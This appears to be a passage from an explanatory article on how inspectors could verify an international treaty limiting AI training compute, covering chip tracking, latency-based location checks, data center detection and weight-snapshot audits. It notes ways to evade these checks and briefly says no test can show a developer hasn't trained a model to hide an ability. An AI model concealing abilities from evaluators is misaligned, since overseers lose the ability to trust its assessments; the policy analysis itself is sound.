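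A limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's threshold and far below what was used to train today's best models. But if training methods keep becoming six times more efficient each year, in a little over two and a half years a developer could stay within the treaty's limit and match a model that now takes 10^26 operations. The draft therefore also forbids research that would reduce the computation needed to train dangerous AI or make the treaty harder to verify. Its drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, though their argument implies that it would work best if states signed it soon.

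### How inspectors could check compliance

Inspectors would start with the chips, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. A treaty could require those factories to number each new chip and report its buyer. This would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and the Megaspeed case shows how quickly a seller can lose track of them.

New chips could also be designed to help verify their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could use this test to confirm that a chip hadn't been moved to China. However, skilled engineers might extract the chip's secret key and use it to reply from another device, and the test doesn't reveal what the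 chip is computing.

Large data centers are hard to hide. A three-month training run of 10^26 operations needs about 26,000 chips, which at 1.4 kilowatts each draw about 36 megawatts, as much as a large factory. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment, and intelligence services can look for the power lines. But detection gets harder every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same result would take only about 1 megawatt two years later, which a warehouse could use without attracting attention.

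Once inside a declared data center, inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from randomly chosen chips and repeat short stretches of the declared training to see whether the results match. If 1% of the chips are secretly doing something else, a check of 300 has a good chance of finding at least one:

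1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

That is far better than the 25% required in the payoff table, but it applies only to chips the inspectors know about. It also assumes that the owner can't forge the snapshots, and a state has better tools for forging them than a smuggler does. Companies would also worry about spying, because an inspector who can repeat part of a training run can learn a lot about how to do it. The two sides might have to jointly build a sealed computer that checks the run and outputs only whether the run passed.

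Governments can't yet reliably verify several things that a treaty might cover. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating attempts, so from outside it can look much like serving customers. No test can prove that a model is safe or that a developer hasn't trained it to hide an ability. The small experiments that researchers use to discover better methods fit on a few chips, and a state can copy weights to a drive that satellites can't detect. To check for these, a treaty would have to rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. An authoritarian state can watch and punish its scientists more easily than a democracy can, so these methods would produce less evidence about the authoritarian state.
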